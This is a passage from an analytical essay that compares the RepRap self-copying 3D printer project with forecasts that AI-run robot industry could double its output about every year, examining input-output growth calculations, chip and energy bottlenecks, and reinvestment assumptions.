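His company, Prusa Research, still uses printers to make printers. When Průša spoke to Raspberry Pi, it had more than 700 printers making parts, which he called "self-replication at scale". It also had over 800 employees and its own assembly line for circuit boards, and it moulded some parts whose design was not going to change. By 2025 it was shipping 10,000 printers a month, according to DesignWanted's *How to make 3D printing more accessible*. If 700 printers made the plastic parts for all of those, each would make a set about every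 two days. At that rate, the company could double its farm in about two days if it kept the new printers and had the other parts for them. It sells them instead, so its growth depends on how many printers people want to buy.

Bowyer's own firm, RepRapPro, which sold RepRap kits and parts, closed in January 2016. It was not bankrupt. In its closing statement, reproduced in Fabbaloo's *RepRapPro Closes* (2016), the company blamed a market "so crowded and so competitive" that a small specialist company could not expand.

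Manufacturers shipped more than a million printers priced under $2,500 in the first quarter of 2025, Tom's Hardware reported. Chinese companies accounted for over 90% of that year's shipments, which rose 26%, according to CONTEXT's *Quarterly Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Rebound Amid Continued Record-Breaking Entry-Level Growth*. At that rate, shipments double every three years, twelve times as long as the first RepRaps and RepStraps took to double in number.

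### Bowyer's forecast and his verdict

In the original proposal, *Wealth Without Money* (2004), Bowyer had imagined very different growth. In his example, a factory machine makes 10,000 plastic combs an hour, while a self-copying printer makes one comb and one copy of itself a day. After 18 days the printers would be making more combs a day than the factory machine, and their total output would catch up about five days later. After a month there would be a printer for everyone on the planet. Bowyer added that raw materials might be "a bit of a bottle-neck", and in 2006 he said that resource limits would stop the growth well before the month was out. He also thought RepRap was unlikely to take off at all.

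In his 2006 address, Bowyer argued that no company would want to sell a self-copying machine, "because one is all they would sell". Buyers would make and sell copies, each undercutting the last, until the price fell to the cost of the materials. Competition did make printers cheap, but companies kept selling them by the million because, at those prices, buyers rarely thought making a copy was worth the work.

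Bowyer still thinks production could move back into homes. In Raspberry Pi's *The future of 3D printing with Dr Adrian Bowyer*, he compares manufacturing to washing clothes, which moved from the home to the town laundry and then back once people could buy washing machines. So far, much of the growth looks more like centralized production than home production. Large print farms increasingly drive demand for cheap printers, according to CONTEXT's *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge*.

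In a recent interview with Prusa Research, Bowyer said he had given the project a 50/50 chance, but had expected that if it succeeded, it would succeed well, "because anything that copies itself grows exponentially". He now considers it "finished in the sense that it's out in the world". He told 3DSourced that he considered the project a success once the team had a complete working copy, and that almost every filament printer today owes something to RepRap.

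By that standard the project succeeded. But mostly the design spread, since anyone can copy a file for free, while a growing share of the machines came from factories. Bowyer had also expected private owners to have roughly as many 3D printers as paper printers. 3DSourced estimated that over 90% of households had no 3D printer, and Bowyer thought the main barrier was that using one still takes some technical ability.

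## Does RepRap's experience count against forecasts of fast robot self-replication?

After the early rush of hand-made printers, the number of RepRaps doubled every six to eight months, with people assembling them and shops supplying the motors. Two recent forecasts put the first doubling time of automated industry at about a year, but they are for an industry that would make everything it needs, including its workers.

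### Forecasts of a yearly doubling

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, divides the future of industry into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, producing a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. In the second, robots replace the workers, and factories full of robots build more robots and factories. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines might double in number in days or weeks.

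Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time of the robot stage in two ways. In 2022 American manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as its buildings and equipment are worth. If the output were put to work as it appeared, compounding would cut that to 1.4 years, before allowing for wear. They expect that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of the robots, and that AI management might speed up production by another two to four times. Their final estimate is a year or less.

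The other estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But its price covers only the use of the factory that built it, and rapid growth would need new factories. Davidson and Hadshar correct for this and for the lower cost of AI brainwork, and again get about a year. In practice, according to *The Industrial Explosion*, the first doublings would probably take a few years.

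They expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. They base their estimate of the eventual top speed on how fast animals reproduce. Fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks, though neither can build a factory. When a reader objected that machines might outdo evolution, they conceded that "upper bound" was the wrong label for this estimate.

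### Calculating growth from what industries buy

Binder (2026) uses much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He assumes that it exists and can run robots, and that no other technology improves. He then calculates how fast an economy without human workers could grow, using US government tables of what every industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables like these in the 1930s, and von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum growth rate of such an economy.

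The calculation has five steps:

1. For each of about 400 industries, find what it buys from the others to make a dollar's worth of output.
2. Add the buildings and equipment it needs for each dollar of yearly output.
3. Add the part of that capital that wears out each year.
4. Replace the workers. A $30,000 robot running around the clock does the physical work of about four people, and a $425,000 slice of a data centre does the thinking for about 130. The economy now has to make these too.
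5. Find the mix of industries in which all of them can grow at the same rate, with all output either used up or reinvested. The highest such rate is the Von Neumann growth rate.

In symbols, x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where x is the output of each industry, Ax is what the industries purchase, Dx is the replacement of worn-out capital, Bx is the capital they need, and g is the growth rate.

An invented economy with two industries shows how this works. To make $1 of materials a year, the materials industry uses up $0.20 of materials and needs $1.50 of machines. To make $1 of machines, the machinery industry uses up $0.40 of materials and needs $0.50 of machines. Machines wear out at 10% a year.

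Suppose the machinery industry makes $100 million of machines a year. It needs $40 million of materials, so the materials industry has to make $50 million, because it uses $10 million itself. The machinery industry needs a stock of $75 million of machines and the materials industry needs $50 million, for a total of $125 million. Replacing worn-out machines takes $12.5 million a year, which leaves $87.5 million for expansion. That is 70% of the existing stock, so g is 0.7 a year and the economy doubles in ln 2/0.7, or almost exactly one year.

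If each industry also needs $0.10 of robots per dollar of output, the stock rises to $140 million, $86 million is left for expansion, and the doubling time increases to about 13.5 months. The robots slow growth only a little because they are cheap compared with the other machines.

The real tables give these results:

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Factories run their present hours | 0.56 | 15 months |
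| Factories run as they could in a national emergency | 0.79 | 11 months |
| The same, with construction delays and costlier mining | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Factories never stop, with the same delays and mining costs | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Emergency running, with delays, mining costs and consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
| Non-stop running, with delays, mining costs and consumption | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

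The delays average one month for equipment and six months for structures, and mining needs twice as much capital as it does today. The last two rows come from a standard economic model of how much people choose to save.

Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but the effect is larger in his detailed figures. If factories run their present hours, robots cost ten times as much and each worker uses ten times as much computing, the doubling time rises from 15 months to just over two years.

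The figures could also be too cautious, because they assume the production methods of 2017. American industry had spent the previous seventy years replacing workers with machinery, which saves labour but requires more capital per dollar of output. If labour had been free, the economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017. He estimates doubling times of four to eight months if producers mix old and new methods, drop offices and driver's cabs, and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.

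### Why RepRap's 48% is the wrong comparison

These forecasts don't require a machine that can copy itself. RepRap attempted unit replication, while the forecasts describe unit growth, in which many different machines together make more of the whole collection. Davidson and Hadshar say that individual robots probably won't be able to replicate themselves. A robot that made none of its own parts would be enough, provided that other machines in the economy made them.

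Whole economies already replicate themselves, and Freitas and Merkle quote Friedman, who calls the factories of the United States an "existence proof". One objection is that an economy includes people, who also have to reproduce. Freitas and Merkle answer that a system which makes all of its own structure is self-replicating whoever controls it. That settles the definition, but not how fast an economy can replicate. People take about twenty years to grow up, so an economy that needs them in fixed proportion cannot double every year. The forecasts therefore depend on machines replacing human labor, the one vitamin in this case.

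A single site that makes everything is harder to find. Freitas and Merkle credit Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit with nearly 100% closure in making and assembling car parts. Ford owned iron mines, coal mines, forests, a railway, a fleet of ore ships and a rubber plantation in Brazil. The Rouge made its own steel and glass, and its power station supplied all its electricity and a third of another plant's. But The Henry Ford museum's *Ford Rouge Factory Tour* (2025) reports that Ford's goal of self-sufficiency was "never completely realized" and that the Rouge never had fewer than 6,000 suppliers. More than 100,000 people worked there at its peak. The Rouge was also built to produce cars, and to copy itself it would have had to make blast furnaces, rolling mills and machine tools as well.

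So RepRap's 48% does not refute the forecasts, because the Rouge suggests that closure gets much easier as a system grows. The Rouge also suggests that even an enormous system can still have thousands of suppliers, so it does not confirm the forecasts either.

### What happens to imports in the calculation

The United States also imports parts, so the result depends on how the calculation counts them. Treating them as free would leave out the economy's equivalent of vitamins, the parts a RepRap can't make for itself.

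The US Bureau of Economic Analysis counts imported goods among each industry's purchases, then enters imports as a negative adjustment so that the totals come out right. The growth calculation leaves trade out and requires the economy to make everything on its list of purchases, so an imported bearing is counted as needing as much steel, electricity and machinery as an American one. The calculation therefore assumes closure rather than demonstrating it, because it takes for granted that American industry could make every such part using its average methods for that type of product.

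The tables can't test that premise very well. BEA says there are no source data on how much of each industry's inputs are imported, so it assumes that every industry imports a given product in the same proportion. If 40% of the bearings sold in America are imported, the tables count 40% of the bearings bought by both washing-machine makers and machine-tool makers as imported, even if the machine-tool makers buy all of theirs from Germany.

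Binder gets similar growth rates for other rich countries, but he treats each of them as self-contained too. The similar rates show that these countries produce things in similar ways, not that any of them could do without imports. The world as a whole has no imports, so this problem doesn't affect a global estimate. It does affect Binder's argument that an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere" and that a country that banned the robots would be overtaken by one that allowed them. A small country would have to be able to make, or keep buying, every part its automated economy needs.

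### Are chips the vitamin?

If any part limits automated industry the way motors and electronics might limit RepRap, it is most likely the advanced chip. When Binder posted his full calculation on LessWrong, an online forum, one reader suggested that doubling the output of cutting-edge chips every year could be the hardest part of doubling physical capital, because the industry is very complex, has long lead times, and might not speed up enough with more money. The reader added that the trouble might start after the fourth doubling rather than the first. Another reader suggested that extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits, might be hard to expand, but that making many more chips with larger features might be quite feasible.

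Replying under the username djbinder, he said chips made up too small a share of physical capital to hold back growth, even if they were expensive, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. He added that he had not looked into this in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector.

The reply about lead times is right up to a point. In an economy growing at 0.6 a year, needing capital two years before it produces anything slows growth as much as needing e^(0.6 × 2), or 3.3, times as much capital that works at once. If chip plants were 3% of all capital, they would slow growth as if they were 10%, which would hinder fast growth but not prevent it. With a five-year delay the multiplier is 20, and the same 3% would slow growth as if it were 60%. Growth would then have to be much slower, which would in turn reduce the multiplier.

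The worry about a hidden bottleneck is justified. Capital figures exist for only about 70 broad groups of industries, so the model gives each industry the average for its group. It assigns a chip plant the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of the electronics industry, although a chip plant needs far more equipment than a plant that assembles computers. The average therefore largely hides the equipment in Friedman's example, where making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of it.

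The number of chips needed is also uncertain. The model includes about $3,300 of data centre per worker replaced. That figure is based on an estimate of the brain's computing power, which has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If AI needed a thousand times more computing, the cost would be $3.3 million per worker. In his reply, he accepts that this "could be a strong drag on economic growth", but he expects the cost to fall quickly.

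Neither side gave figures for how fast chip plants and lithography machines could multiply, so the dispute remains open. His answer is more convincing for an economy that already has a large chip industry than for one that still has to build it. Until new plants open, the capacity of existing ones limits growth, even if they are a small share of total capital. Using older types of chip might avoid this limit. If that made robots and computing ten times as expensive, the figures above suggest a doubling time of about two years.

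### If people still do one task in 20

Binder also considers what happens if some work can't be automated. He argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to that task, and production can grow twentyfold before there are too few workers.

The 1/(1 − c) rule applies here too. With c at 95%, a fixed supply of human work is enough for 20 times the output, or 4.3 doublings, which would take five years at 14 months each. After that, output could grow only as fast as the workforce unless machines had learned to do the last task, which he expects they would have.

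The argument assumes that any worker can do the remaining work. A million redundant drivers won't help much if the missing task is adjusting lithography machines, which takes ten years to learn. The argument also applies only to labor. If the missing 5% is a type of chip, freeing people from other jobs does not produce more of those chips, so the present supply is what matters.

RepRap gives some reason to doubt that the last few per cent of self-replication will be achieved on schedule. Sells's three-year plan left out the motors and chips, and owners still have to buy them. But RepRap relied on volunteers, who could buy those parts cheaply and had little reason to find a way for the machine to make them. An economy whose growth was held back by one task that machines couldn't do would have an enormous incentive to automate it.

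### How fast can a power supply copy itself?

Automated industry also has to produce its own energy (energy closure), which RepRap never attempted. The relevant measure is energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to generate the energy used to make it. A reader who replied to *The Industrial Explosion* put this at one to four years for solar panels and about half a year for a wind turbine in Brazil. The reader concluded that a solar-powered factory would need at least a year to copy itself, and probably several years counting batteries and the factory's own construction.

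The one-year minimum is slightly too long, because new panels start to contribute before the whole set is finished. If T is the payback time and a fraction f of the energy goes into making more panels, the power supply can grow at a rate of f/T and double in (T × ln 2)/f. With a payback time of one year and all the energy going into panels, it could double in 8.3 months. If half the energy went to other things, doubling would take 17 months. With a payback time of four years, doubling would take at least 2.8 years.

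This limits an economy that runs on today's solar panels. Binder finds that, at present costs, giving up fossil fuels would push the doubling time closer to two years than one. Coal and gas could power panel manufacturing at first, so the limit would apply only when solar power had to supply most of the energy for its own growth.

Others replied that nothing in physics requires a payback time of a year. Duckweed, a floating plant, runs on sunlight and can double in a few days. Binder has since sketched a solar power system with a payback time of about 10 days, including storage and 1,000 km of power lines. Most of the reduction comes from using very little material and designing everything to last only one year. Counting the factories that make it, the system could double in roughly two weeks. But nobody has built it, and it relies on a type of solar cell that isn't yet made on a large scale.

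### Starting from today's economy

Doubling every year is the maximum growth rate for an economy that already consists mostly of machinery, metals, construction and power plants. Today's rich countries are very different. Binder estimates that the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. From that starting point, he finds that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Machinery output would grow much faster, because it is now so small compared with what the new economy would need. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

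Even this assumes that automation works from the first day and that investors respond at once. It may also underestimate how long some projects take. One critic of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a new mine normally takes more than ten years of exploration and study, then 1.8 years of planning and permits and 2.6 years of construction. The critic argued that raw material prices would soar in the meantime. Binder replies to worries of this kind that mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. But the delay would remain. Even if companies skipped exploration and opened known deposits, the other steps would take 4.4 years at the present pace, or nearly four doublings at 14 months each. Robots could build mines faster and governments could issue permits faster, but the model assumes that they will.

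RepRap's experience is most relevant to whether owners would choose to reinvest. Prusa Research sold its new printers instead of using them to expand its own farm. In the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one participant conceded that the estimates assume 100% reinvestment, and that doublings would take five times as long if people kept reinvesting only 20% of output.

Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high. Suppose two countries start with equal output and each could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first will have about twice the output of the second after two years. A government that feared its rival's army might well reinvest heavily to avoid falling behind. But most of the economy consists of companies, and a printer company has no such reason to build printers that nobody will buy. Doubling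 every year for long would therefore take an arms race or some other source of almost unlimited demand.

Neither forecast is based on a measured case of robots building robots without people. Davidson and Hadshar say the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, and they estimate that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. Binder wrote in August 2026 that the economy still had few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to build them.
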